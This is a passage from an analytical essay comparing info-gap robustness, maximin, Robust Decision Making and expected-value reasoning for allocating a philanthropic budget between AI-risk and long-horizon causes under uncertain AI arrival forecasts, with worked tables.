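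Budgets with 45% to 68% in AI-risk work illustrate this, because they all meet the target of 4.5 under any arrival distribution. At 68%, the values for the three periods are 6.8, 5.36 and 4.56. A favorable error of 0.39 would raise the expected value to 6.5, which the 60/40 mix can never reach. A funder who needs only 4.5 but would welcome 6.5 therefore has a reason to prefer 68% to 60%, although the guaranteed minimum falls from 5.2 to 4.56.

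## The objection that the answer depends on the starting forecast

Every robustness horizon in the worked example is a distance from forecast A. If A is far from the truth, a portfolio can be very robust around A and still miss its target. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has pressed this objection since 2006, when he launched a campaign to stop info-gap theory from spreading in Australia. He usually calls the theory "voodoo decision theory".

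### Robustness around a poor estimate

Ben-Haim offers info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, and Sniedovich judges it on that basis. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) describes such uncertainty as having a poor estimate, a vast range of possibilities, and no likelihoods. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) points out that the robustness calculation widens the set of possibilities around the estimate only until the decision misses its target, so the decision's performance further out doesn't affect the result. Without likelihoods, the analyst has no reason to think that the truth lies near the estimate rather than in the part the calculation never reached.

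Sniedovich concludes that info-gap analysis measures only local robustness, meaning robustness around one starting point. His online *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares it to looking for treasure somewhere in Australia by searching only around Melbourne, because that was the first guess.

Sniedovich proves that, as a consequence, possibilities beyond the point of failure can't change the horizon. For example, the AI-heavy portfolio's horizon is 0.295 whether or not the funder thinks late arrival could have a 90% chance, because the calculation ends at a distribution that gives it 54.5%. Sniedovich takes this as proof that the method ignores how severe the uncertainty is. The result is less strange given that the horizon measures the distance to the nearest failure, which shouldn't depend on what lies beyond it, though it would be a serious fault in a measure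 meant to count possibilities.

His own example is an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a result of at least 10. With estimated values of 16 and 14, the most robust choice puts 60% in the first asset and has a horizon of about 7.2. With estimates of 20 and 20, it puts 50% in each and has a horizon of about 14.1. If the two estimates add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 moves its recommended share from 0% to 100%. An investor who regards the estimates as guesses has no reason to prefer any of these answers over the others.

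Sniedovich accepts that data and experience can justify an estimate. But he argues that the uncertainty is then not severe, so users of info-gap theory cannot claim both a justified estimate and severe uncertainty.

He also argues that the measure is old. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) identifies it with the radius of stability, the size of the largest region around a starting point in which a system stays stable. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) quotes uses of the term from 1957, about stars that outside forces sweep away, and from 1962, about numerical formulas. The AI-heavy horizon of 0.295 fits the definition because it is the radius of the largest total-variation set around forecast A in which the portfolio is always worth at least 4.5. Engineers use the radius of stability to guard against small disturbances, but errors in arrival forecasts may not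 be small.

### The worked example from other starting points

Suppose the funder had started from forecast B, which gives early, middle and late arrival chances of 25%, 35% and 40%, or from forecast C, which gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. Forecast C is plausible, since its 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2045 is close to what the expert panel's converted figures imply. The target is still 4.5, and *h* is again the share of probability on the wrong dates.

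| Starting forecast | AI-heavy expected value | AI-heavy horizon | Diversified expected value | Diversified horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%, 35%, 25%) | 6.33 | 0.295 | 4.98 | 0.171 |
| B (25%, 35%, 40%) | 5.40 | 0.145 | 5.40 | 0.321 |
| C (10%, 20%, 70%) | 4.02 | Misses the target | 6.12 | 0.579 |

The AI-heavy portfolio is more robust under A. Under B the portfolios have the same expected value, but the diversified one tolerates more than twice as much error. Under C the AI-heavy portfolio fails even if the forecast has no error.

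A much smaller change than the one from A to B is enough to reverse the order. Moving one point of probability from early to late arrival in the starting forecast lowers the AI-heavy horizon by a point and raises the diversified one by a point. The horizons under A are 12.4 points apart, so they meet after a move of about 6 points, when the probability is roughly 34% for early arrival and 31% for late arrival. The ranking by expected value reverses only after a move of 15 points. At this target, the robustness ranking is therefore more sensitive to the starting forecast than the expected-value ranking is.

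This sensitivity is limited, because under total variation a horizon can't change by more than the starting forecast moves. A small move can therefore eliminate a short horizon but not a long one. If a portfolio is safe everywhere within 0.295 of A, it must be safe everywhere within 0.145 of any forecast that is 0.15 from A. The same limit applies to an example in the *Frequently Asked Questions* by Daphne Do, a student of Sniedovich's. Two decisions have equal robustness around an estimate, but when the estimate moves slightly, one keeps its robustness and the other loses all of it. With the circular sets in her example, this can happen only if the original robustness was no larger than the move.

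Forecast C also shows that a portfolio can still meet its target under a forecast beyond its horizon. C is 0.45 from A, far beyond the diversified portfolio's horizon of 0.171, yet that portfolio does better under C than under A. Its horizon measures only the most harmful shift, which moves probability from late to early arrival. C moves probability the other way, which helps the portfolio. C is also beyond the AI-heavy portfolio's horizon, and that portfolio does miss its target under C.

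Sniedovich suggests including the estimate in the notation and referring to robustness in the neighbourhood of that estimate. Analysts could easily do this by writing "tolerates errors of up to 29.5 points in forecast A", which is accurate, instead of "robust to timeline errors", which makes it easy to forget forecasts B and C.

### The dispute over maximin

Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from around 1940, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich illustrates it with sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another may contain as little as $2 or as much as $500 million. Under maximin, one chooses the first envelope because it guarantees at least $201.

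His paper proves that the info-gap robustness calculation is a case of this rule. The decision-maker chooses a portfolio and a horizon together, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst arrival distribution within that horizon. The payoff is

*h* if EV(*w*, *p*) ≥ *r*, and 0 otherwise.

If a funder chooses the AI-heavy portfolio and a horizon of 0.25, the opponent can lower the expected value only to 4.78, so the funder receives 0.25. At a horizon of 0.30, the opponent can lower it to 4.47, and the funder receives nothing. The most the funder can secure with this portfolio is its robustness horizon, 0.295.

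Ben-Haim has long denied that this is worst-case analysis. In a 1999 passage that the *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes, he calls robust reliability "emphatically not a worst-case analysis" because the sets grow without end, so every bad event is milder than some event in a larger set. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* likewise calls the method "operationally distinct" from min-max, the version of maximin for losses, because the analyst doesn't have to know the worst case. Sniedovich replies that the worst case that matters is a missed target. Within any one set, a decision either always meets the target or sometimes misses it, however many larger sets there are.

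Sniedovich's proof is correct, and Ben-Haim's 1999 reason doesn't apply to arrival distributions. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so each portfolio has a worst case. The AI-heavy portfolio does worst when AI is certain to arrive late, where it is worth 2.8, and the diversified portfolio does worst when AI is certain to arrive early, where it is worth 4.0.

*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) draws a more useful distinction. A min-max analyst wants to know how bad the worst case is, while an info-gap analyst wants to know how wrong the models can be before the result is unacceptable. The two methods can rank portfolios differently. Ordinary maximin over all arrival distributions ranks the diversified portfolio above the AI-heavy one, by 4.0 to 2.8, and needs no forecast. Info-gap analysis from forecast A, with a target of 4.5, ranks the AI-heavy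 portfolio higher. Both calculations have the form of maximin, but the payoff is good done in the first and distance from A in the second.

The label doesn't change the numbers, but it matters to the theory's claim to be new, since Ben-Haim's books describe it as "radically different" from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, argues that older methods had already filled any gap the theory could claim to fill. The connection to those methods is also useful, because Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under rather general conditions, any option an info-gap analysis selects is also maximal for a suitable set of probability distributions, meaning that no rival has a better expected result under every distribution in the set.

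None of this settles the objection about the starting forecast. Sniedovich says the flaw is relying on a single estimate and the values near it. He does not object to maximin itself, which he thinks works well over a properly chosen range.

### Unstated judgements of plausibility

Info-gap theory became popular among ecologists, who have used it to plan nature reserves and protect threatened species. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed these applications in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* and found that they dealt almost entirely with uncertain parameters. The studies typically ignored uncertainty about the structure of the model, which can be just as severe. An analysis of cause rankings that varies the arrival dates but holds the value curves fixed also ignores this structural uncertainty.

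They were also concerned about sensitivity to initial estimates, the local analysis, the arbitrary choice of error model, and how analysts bring in plausibility. An info-gap model assigns no likelihoods to errors, but before acting on a horizon, someone has to decide whether errors beyond it are believable. Hayes and colleagues call this use of plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise", in a passage Sniedovich quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008, later updated).

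Hayes had put it more gently in a 2011 report for an Australian centre for risk analysis. Sniedovich's page on the report, *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, quotes his warning that analysts who choose info-gap to avoid specifying a probability distribution may be disappointed to find that they must specify how plausible the possible values are.

A funder who calls the AI-heavy portfolio safe because its horizon is 0.295 is assuming that forecast A places fewer than 30 percentage points of probability too early. Someone who takes forecast C seriously would reject that assumption, and the calculation doesn't show which of them is right.

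The criticism is most damaging to studies that don't state their judgement of whether a given robustness is large. Ben-Haim says the analyst must make this judgement. A funder can make it and defend it with evidence, but can't also claim to have avoided all judgements about which errors are likely.

### The best available forecast

Ben-Haim replies to Sniedovich that all theories of robustness start with the analyst's models, and that refusing to use a model because it may be wrong would leave people unable to act. The philosopher of science Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), sees a practical advantage in letting analysts use their best scientific model directly, without complicated averaging of several models. But Sprenger asks what justifies trusting a single model that may be highly biased.

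The ecologist Mark Burgman has defended info-gap for people who have already reached a decision. They eventually have to buy the reserve or build the fence, and they naturally want to know how wrong the model behind that decision can be. Sniedovich replies in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* that ecologists have not used the theory this way. They have presented it as a method for finding robust decisions, and one paper that Burgman co-wrote recommends it as standard practice in reserve planning.

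Burgman's question is reasonable for a foundation that has already adopted forecast A and the AI-heavy portfolio, and 0.295 is a good answer to it. A foundation that is still choosing has a harder problem, because the order of robustness is secure only if forecast A is accurate to within about 6 points. Even if forecast A is the best available, nobody has a track record on transformative AI that could support a claim of that accuracy.

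The reply does weaken one step in Sniedovich's argument. If A is the best estimate, it is more credible than a distribution picked at random, which gives some reason to worry more about errors near A than about distant ones. This reasoning requires giving up the claim that the uncertainty is severe in Sniedovich's sense, but most funders can do without that claim. Forecasts of transformative AI are poor but better than rumours, and a check against moderate errors is still worth having.

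### Sets that grow without limit

Ben-Haim has also rejected the word "local", arguing that the sets keep expanding, usually without bound, as *h* grows. The argument still appears in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, which describes its sets of possible disease rates as an unbounded family that presumes no worst case, although a disease rate cannot exceed 100%. The sets of arrival distributions are also bounded. No distribution is more than 0.75 from forecast A in total variation, so the set at *h* = 0.75 contains every possible distribution.

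Where the calculation stops matters more than whether the sets have a limit. For the AI-heavy portfolio, it stops at 0.295. The analyst can define larger sets, but by Sniedovich's theorem they do not affect the answer.

Ben-Haim's better version of this reply is that confidence is justified only near the model if the horizon is small, but over a wide range if it is large. The 60/40 mix is the extreme case because it meets the target of 4.5 under every arrival distribution. It is therefore equally robust from A, B, C or any other starting point, so Sniedovich's objection does not apply to it. Sniedovich calls such decisions "super-robust" in *A Guided Tour of Info-Gap's Robustness Analysis* (2009) and says that they rarely exist. They exist here only because the target is modest. No split of this budget is worth more than 5.2 under every distribution, so a funder who needs 5.3 has to rely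 on a forecast.

### Several starting forecasts

Sniedovich himself says that anyone facing severe uncertainty should repeat the analysis from other estimates. In his 2011 report, Hayes considers two equally credible experts whose estimates lead to different recommendations. He writes that info-gap analysis may then be unable to identify the best action, but that low robustness at the point where the preference changes would at least show that current knowledge is too weak for a reliable decision. A funder faces this situation with forecasts A and B.

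One way to combine the results is to take each portfolio's shortest horizon across all the starting forecasts. The choice of forecasts then needs care, because B and C both put more probability on late arrival than A does, which favours the diversified portfolio. A funder impressed by recent evidence of fast progress might add a forecast D, with chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. Under D the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 7.74 and the diversified one is worth 4.44, just below the target.

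| Starting forecasts | AI-heavy | Diversified | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.295 | 0.171 | Unlimited |
| A and B | 0.145 | 0.171 | Unlimited |
| A, B and C | Misses under C | 0.171 | Unlimited |
| A, B, C and D | Misses under C | Misses under D | Unlimited |

Adding a forecast to the list can shorten a horizon but never lengthen it, so a long enough list will rule out any portfolio that isn't safe everywhere. The list also gives a fringe forecast as much influence as a well-supported one. If the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that A is the better forecast and a 20% chance that C is, the AI-heavy portfolio's expected value is 0.8 × 6.33 + 0.2 × 4.02 = 5.87, which is above the target of 4.5 and the diversified portfolio's 5.21. It would fall below the target only if C had more than 79% of the weight. But a funder who can supply those weights can rank the portfolios by expected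 value instead. Without weights, the funder still has to judge which forecasts are plausible enough to list.

### The distance between credible forecasts

A funder can also keep A as the only starting point and compare the horizons with the distances from A to other credible forecasts. The forecasts all have to concern the same milestone, or the distances will partly reflect differences in how the milestone is defined.

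Forecast B is 0.15 from A, which is inside both portfolios' horizons, so both are certain to meet the target under B. Outside a portfolio's horizon, the distance from A doesn't show whether the portfolio meets the target. Forecast D is 0.30 from A, just outside the AI-heavy portfolio's horizon, yet that portfolio is worth more under D than under any of the other three forecasts. Forecast C is further from A, and the AI-heavy portfolio misses the target under it. For a credible forecast outside the horizon, a funder has to calculate the portfolio's value directly, which takes one line of arithmetic.

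Once the funder has done this, the horizon adds nothing about that forecast. It is still useful for forecasts that nobody has published, since the diversified portfolio meets its target under every distribution within 17 points of A. This matters because published forecasts may differ from each other by much less than the error they share.

### Methods without a central forecast

If the analysis starts from several forecasts, the set at *h* = 0 contains all of them instead of a single distribution. The sets are still nested but no longer satisfy contraction, so this is an info-gap model by Ben-Haim's 2001 account but not by his 2004 one.

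In practice, the result now depends mostly on which scenarios are on the list. With *h* fixed at zero, the funder compares the portfolios' lowest expected values across four scenarios, which are 4.02 for the AI-heavy portfolio, 4.44 for the diversified one and 5.28 for the 60/40 mix. This is ordinary maximin, which needs neither a centre nor a horizon. Info-gap analysis adds a margin of error around each scenario. The margin is useful because the diversified portfolio passes under A, B and C but would fail if A placed 18 percentage points of probability too late. Comparing horizons with distances nominally keeps the centre, but the funder still has to test directly any credible forecast that lies outside the horizon.

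Sniedovich would drop the centre. The *Guided Tour* defines global robustness as the size of the largest set of possibilities in which a decision meets its target, wherever they are. For arrival forecasts, one way to measure size is to count every combination of the three probabilities equally. The AI-heavy portfolio meets the target of 4.5 under 84% of the combinations and the diversified portfolio under 89%, which reverses their order around A. By the same count, the set within the diversified portfolio's horizon of A contains only 18% of the combinations, so most of those in which the portfolio succeeds lie outside it. The corresponding set for the AI-heavy portfolio contains 49%.

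These percentages depend on how the analyst divides the future into periods. Suppose the analyst splits the early period into 2027–2029 and 2030–2032, with the same portfolio values in both. There are now more ways to put a lot of probability on early arrival, so the percentages change even though the grants have not. Splitting the late period at 2100 has the opposite effect.

| Periods | AI-heavy meets 4.5 | Diversified meets 4.5 |
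|---|---|---|
| Early, middle, late | 84% | 89% |
| Early period split in two | 96% | 75% |
| Late period split in two | 66% | 98% |

Counting all combinations equally is close to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sniedovich notes that this principle works only if the analyst can construct a suitable set of possibilities. Arrival dates have no natural set, so the ranking depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between periods. This is worse than depending on a forecast, because evidence about AI can show that a forecast is too early or too late, but no evidence can show that three periods are more correct than four.

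## Whether greater robustness is a reason to prefer an allocation

With forecast A and a target of 4.5, the AI-heavy portfolio tolerates an error of up to 29.5 points and the diversified portfolio up to 17.1. A funder who accepts both figures may still ask why greater robustness is a reason to choose the AI-heavy portfolio. Ben-Haim and his co-authors argue both that people who lack trustworthy probabilities ought to choose the more robust option and that more robust options are more likely to succeed.

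### The case for robust satisficing

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that probabilities are often too doubtful to support the calculations people base on them. In such conditions, they write, the aspiration to maximise utility "may be self-deceptive". The option with the highest expected value is then best only according to numbers that people have little reason to believe. They propose robust satisficing, which aims for a good-enough outcome, as a standard of rational choice, not merely as a way to save effort.

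This makes it different from the satisficing that the economist Herbert Simon described. Simon's satisficer looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, which avoids a longer search. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that this advantage doesn't carry over to a choice among options already in view. A funder who has both portfolios' expected values in a table has already finished searching.

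The charge of self-deception applies to horizons too, though, because they also depend on forecast A and on the same value curves.

Maximising the chance of meeting a target makes sense when exceeding it adds little value, which is rarely true of grants. An animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night gains little from finding twice as much, so it should maximise its chance of finding enough. But if a grant portfolio worth 4.5 is acceptable, one worth 7 still does much more good, and the horizon doesn't measure that difference.

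### Robustness and the chance of success

*Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support* (Ben-Haim 2007), a lecture on conservation and design, discusses theorems on the probability of "survival", meaning that the target is met. According to these theorems, under severe uncertainty, a robust-satisficing decision is more likely to meet the target than one that optimises the outcome on the best model. If this held for cause allocations, even a funder who cares only about probabilities would have a reason to use horizons when the probabilities are unknown.

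Any such theorem needs a condition that connects horizons to probabilities, because a horizon alone gives only a minimum chance of success. The AI-heavy portfolio meets its target whenever forecast A is wrong by no more than 29.5 points, so its chance of success is at least the chance of an error that small. For the diversified portfolio, the minimum is the chance of an error of no more than 17.1 points, which can't be higher. But a portfolio can also succeed when the error is larger than its horizon, as the diversified one does under forecast C, and the minimum leaves those successes out. The diversified portfolio may therefore still be more likely to succeed overall.

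Greater robustness is a reason to prefer an allocation if the more robust option succeeds in every case where the other does. It then can't have a lower chance of success, whatever the probabilities are. For example, forecast A gives the highest expected value, 6.60, to a budget entirely in AI-risk work, which has a horizon of 2.10 / 8.0 = 0.263. Moving a tenth of the money to long-horizon causes produces the AI-heavy portfolio, which has a longer horizon of 0.295. Both allocations fail only when too much of the probability belongs on late arrival, and the AI-heavy portfolio meets the target of 4.5 under every distribution where the all-AI-risk budget does. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed despite its lower predicted value, which is the pattern Ben-Haim's theorems describe.

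The AI-heavy and diversified portfolios don't satisfy this condition, because each succeeds in cases where the other fails. Late AI arrival hurts the AI-heavy portfolio, while early arrival hurts the diversified one.

Under a different condition, the portfolio with the larger horizon does have at least as good a chance of success. Suppose the only possible errors are swaps between early and late arrival, and an error of any given size is equally likely in either direction. The AI-heavy portfolio fails if forecast A placed more than 29.5 points of probability too early, and the diversified one fails if the forecast placed more than 17.1 points too late. Since a smaller error is enough to make the diversified portfolio fail, the AI-heavy portfolio is at least as likely to succeed.

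However, funders often have reasons to expect errors in one direction. Someone who thinks public opposition will slow AI down would worry more that forecast A is too early than that it is too late. It doesn't help to assume only that large errors are less likely than small ones. Hall and Harvey made this kind of assumption in a 2009 paper on flood risk, where they wrote that values become "increasingly unlikely" as they diverge from the estimate. Sniedovich, who quotes the paper in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, objects that Ben-Haim's own books contain no such assumption.

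For example, suppose that forecast A may have put up to 40 points too early or up to 20 points too late. Suppose also that the likelihood of an error peaks at zero and falls steadily to nothing at the limit in each direction, so that small errors are more likely than large ones, as Hall and Harvey assumed. Then the diversified portfolio has a 0.7% chance of missing its target, compared with 4.6% for the AI-heavy portfolio, even though the diversified portfolio has the shorter horizon.

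Even symmetry is not enough once the middle period's probability can also change. Counting all combinations equally treats errors of the same size alike, but it still favours the diversified portfolio, by 89% to 84%. A funder who wants whichever of these two portfolios has the better chance of success therefore has to judge which way forecast A is likely to be wrong.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed their own method for decisions of this kind, Robust Decision Making (RDM), around 2000. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions.

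An RDM analyst runs a computer model many times with different assumptions to generate many possible futures. The analyst tests each strategy in all of them, then uses an algorithm to find the conditions under which each strategy fails. People can then design new strategies to cope with those conditions and repeat the analysis.

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked when governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They compared taxes, subsidies and a combination across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and there were large gains from either expanding the new technologies or learning about them through use. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only to show which ones would favour each policy. The combination was preferable when severe climate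 damage and an economy with such gains were both at least moderately likely.

For the two portfolios, a similar analysis would identify the arrival distributions under which each one fails. If the chance of arrival in the middle period stays at 35%, the AI-heavy portfolio misses 4.5 when the chance of late arrival is above 54.5%, and the diversified portfolio misses it when the chance of early arrival is above 57.1%. The info-gap calculation found the same limits but expressed them as distances from forecast A, which are harder for a funder to assess than these conditions. The conditions also show that the portfolios fail in opposite directions, which the horizons of 0.295 and 0.171 don't.

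*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) tested both methods on the problem of choosing a path for greenhouse-gas emissions when the climate might respond abruptly. It used a version of an economic model of climate change from an earlier study, *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012), which had compared decision rules. In this version, a major Atlantic ocean current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold, and the test allowed for policymakers learning about the threshold over time. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, the test covered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities.

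Hall and colleagues report that info-gap analysis and RDM led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Analysts using either method represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies whose results are insensitive to that uncertainty. The methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of imprecise information about probabilities. Info-gap analysis, for instance, measures protection from bad results separately from the potential for windfalls, while RDM analysts often use regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available in the same future.

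Sniedovich objected that, with so few cases, the researchers could have checked every strategy against every combination. A computer could quickly calculate all 10,648 results, and the researchers would not have needed to work outward from an estimate. He also complained that the draft didn't specify how the model scored the strategies, so readers couldn't check the results.

The partial agreement is reassuring about the mechanics of both methods, but it is weak evidence that either leads to good choices. Both used the same climate model and preferred robust strategies, so they could share the same errors. A better test would compare long-run results, but Mogensen and Thorstad note that it is too early to observe any. Existing studies of RDM examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

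The draft also claims less for robustness than Ben-Haim does. It describes both methods as showing decision-makers the trade-offs without strictly ranking the options. Sniedovich replies by citing passages where Ben-Haim does rank options, including an instruction to choose the most robust of several good-enough policies. The draft's claim is easier to defend, because a funder can treat the portfolios' tolerance for error as useful information without accepting that it should choose the portfolio with the longer horizon.

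### Probabilities behind the measure

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing as a decision rule. They discuss the rule as part of RDM and set info-gap analysis aside, so their arguments don't necessarily apply to robustness horizons.

They first explain why robustness is attractive. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers who lack firm probabilities to make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. But a policy that is best on that guess can be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Choosing by the worst case, on the other hand, lets the most extreme probabilities decide everything. If two policies do equally badly at the extremes, the worst-case rule ranks them equally, even when one does much better under moderate assumptions.

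RDM avoids both problems by favouring policies that do acceptably well across a wide range of possibilities, but it then needs a way to compare the widths of ranges. If the wider range is the one that contains more of the plausible probability distributions, someone has to decide how to count them. RDM's developers trace their rule to one that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, which gives every possible distribution equal weight. Those weights are themselves probabilities, which RDM was supposed to do without.

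Assigning probabilities to the forecasts can undermine the info-gap approach, according to an argument that Mogensen and Thorstad take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A funder who gives forecasts A, B and C a one-third chance each of being right can average them into a single forecast, with 25% on early, 30% on middle and 45% on late arrival. The funder can then rank the portfolios by expected value, without any measure of robustness.

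Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible response to the argument, which assumes that exactly one of the forecasts is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, represented by the whole set of distributions. On this view, no member of the set is the true one, so a measure of how much of the set favours a policy is not a probability.

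They aren't sure that this reply works, for good reason. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. Most RDM studies also count possible futures instead of distributions, and exactly one future will happen, so a count that gives every future equal weight is very hard to distinguish from a probability. In a 1972 paper on planning, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta said that their own measure of robustness was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing acceptable outcomes at 1 and all others at 0.

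Info-gap analysis avoids the counting problem because a horizon is the distance to the nearest failure, so no one has to count distributions to find that the AI-heavy portfolio fails at 29.5 points. But the same feature exposes it to the complaint about extremes, since a single distribution at the edge of the set determines the horizon. A funder who treats the longer horizon as a reason to choose a portfolio is also relying on probabilities again. If the portfolios fail in opposite directions, whether the longer horizon is a reason to choose depends on which errors are likely. Joyce's view would not help Ben-Haim here, because Ben-Haim describes one member of the set as the true distribution and says only that nobody knows which.

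### Good enough or best

The second challenge is that a concern for robustness doesn't require settling for a good enough option. Starr's rule, for example, picks the option that is best under the largest share of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why RDM instead looks for the option that is acceptable under the largest share.

Their answer compares the distributions to voters. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite, while RDM's works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every candidate they find acceptable. With the four forecasts as voters and 4.5 as the standard for approval, the two systems produce different winners.

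| Voter | AI-heavy | Diversified | 60/40 mix | Favourite | Approves of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 6.33 | 4.98 | 5.52 | AI-heavy | All three |
| Forecast B | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.40 | Tie | All three |
| Forecast C | 4.02 | 6.12 | 5.28 | Diversified | Diversified, mix |
| Forecast D | 7.74 | 4.44 | 5.76 | AI-heavy | AI-heavy, mix |

The AI-heavy portfolio wins under plurality voting because it ranks first under two of the four forecasts. The mix is not the sole top choice under any forecast, but it wins under approval voting because it is acceptable under all four.

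Mogensen and Thorstad see preventing vote-splitting as the main advantage of approval voting. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination, its supporters divide 30–30 and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the tax would lose. This matters for budgets because an analyst can divide options almost without limit. A list could include portfolios with 59%, 60% and 61% in AI-risk work, and the extra entries shouldn't change which kind of portfolio wins.

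The advantage depends on a fixed standard for approval. RDM usually sets the standard by regret, so adding an option can make an existing one unacceptable. Lempert and his co-authors defend regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection from vote-splitting matters much more. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If no available policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have a regret of zero despite the catastrophe.

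They acknowledge that, although the analogy supports approval voting over voting for a single favourite, there are many other voting systems, including some that need no standard of acceptability. In one of these, each voter gives every candidate a score. If the scores are the expected values in the table, the AI-heavy portfolio gets the highest total, 23.49, against 21.96 for the mix and 20.94 for the diversified portfolio. Adding the scores ranks the portfolios in the same order as averaging the four forecasts and maximising expected value.

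Another worry is that satisficing could permit a clearly inferior choice, as long as it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that passing the test can be necessary without being sufficient, so the decision-maker can choose among the passing options on other grounds. For instance, a funder who trusts forecast A can choose, from the splits that are sure to meet 4.5, the one with the highest expected value under that forecast, which puts 68% in AI-risk work.

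### Averaging the forecasts

A defender of expected value would tell the funder to average the credible forecasts, however roughly, and choose the allocation with the highest expected value. With equal weights on A, B and C, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 5.25 and the diversified portfolio 5.50, but putting everything into long-horizon work is worth 5.70. Under constant returns, the highest expected value always comes from putting everything into a single cause, unless the causes tie.

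This answer depends heavily on which forecasts are included. Adding forecast D, again with equal weights, moves the whole budget to the other cause.

| Forecasts averaged | All AI-risk | All long-horizon | AI-heavy | Diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5.20 | 5.70 | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| A, B, C and D | 6.00 | 4.73 | 5.87 | 5.24 |

Small changes in the weights can have the same effect. With 40% on A, 33% on B and 27% on C, the best allocation is entirely long-horizon work. Moving one percentage point from C to A makes it entirely AI-risk work. The two allocations are then nearly equal on the averaged forecast, so a maximiser can fairly reply that choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. But the long-horizon budget is worth 3.90 if A is right, compared with 6.60 for the AI-risk budget, and the AI-risk budget is worth 3.60 if C is right, compared with 7.80 for the long-horizon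 budget.

Much of this instability comes from assuming constant returns. Suppose instead that, in each cause, money beyond the first 60% of the budget does half as much good. On the average of A, B and C, the best allocation is then the diversified portfolio, with 40% for AI-risk work and 60% for long-horizon work. Adding D to the average makes the 60/40 mix best, so the AI-risk share rises from 40% to 60% instead of from 0% to 100%. A funder with no concern for robustness can therefore still have a good reason to diversify, because the best grants in each cause run out.

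Equal weights are not neutral, either. If a second survey produced a forecast identical to C, an equal average would count that view twice, even if both surveys had asked the same experts. A worst-case comparison wouldn't change. But averaging accounts for how far an allocation exceeds or misses the target, and a horizon ignores both. For a funder with decent grounds for the weights, averaging is the better guide.

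A funder might also combine the two approaches by maximising the averaged expected value among only those allocations that never fall below 4.5. With constant returns and equal weights on A, B and C, the best of these has 45% in AI-risk work and is worth about 5.48. That is 4% less than the 5.70 from long-horizon work alone, which would be worth nothing if AI arrived early. Compared with the diversified portfolio, this allocation puts five more percentage points of the budget into AI-risk work, which lowers the averaged value by only 0.025 and removes any chance of missing the target. This answers the question of why anyone should satisfice instead of optimising with robustness counted in, because funders can do both, provided that the minimum is one they really need.

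### Regret and the rest of the field

It matters whether the minimum is a real need, because people also want to avoid embarrassment. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord warns against choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. People avoid projects that AI might suddenly make obsolete after years of work, because they don't want to feel like fools. But even if AI does make a project obsolete, starting it can still have been the right choice, given what people knew at the time.

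If AI arrives early, the 60/40 mix does 3.0 less good than the AI-heavy portfolio, which is its largest shortfall from the best of the three portfolios. The largest shortfall is 4.0 for the AI-heavy portfolio, if AI arrives late, and 5.0 for the diversified one, if AI arrives early. Someone who wants to limit regret would therefore choose the mix, although under forecast A its expected value is 0.81 lower than the AI-heavy portfolio's. A funder whose programme would suffer if the value fell below 4.5 has a reason to accept that loss, but choosing the mix mainly to avoid looking foolish is the mistake that Ord describes.

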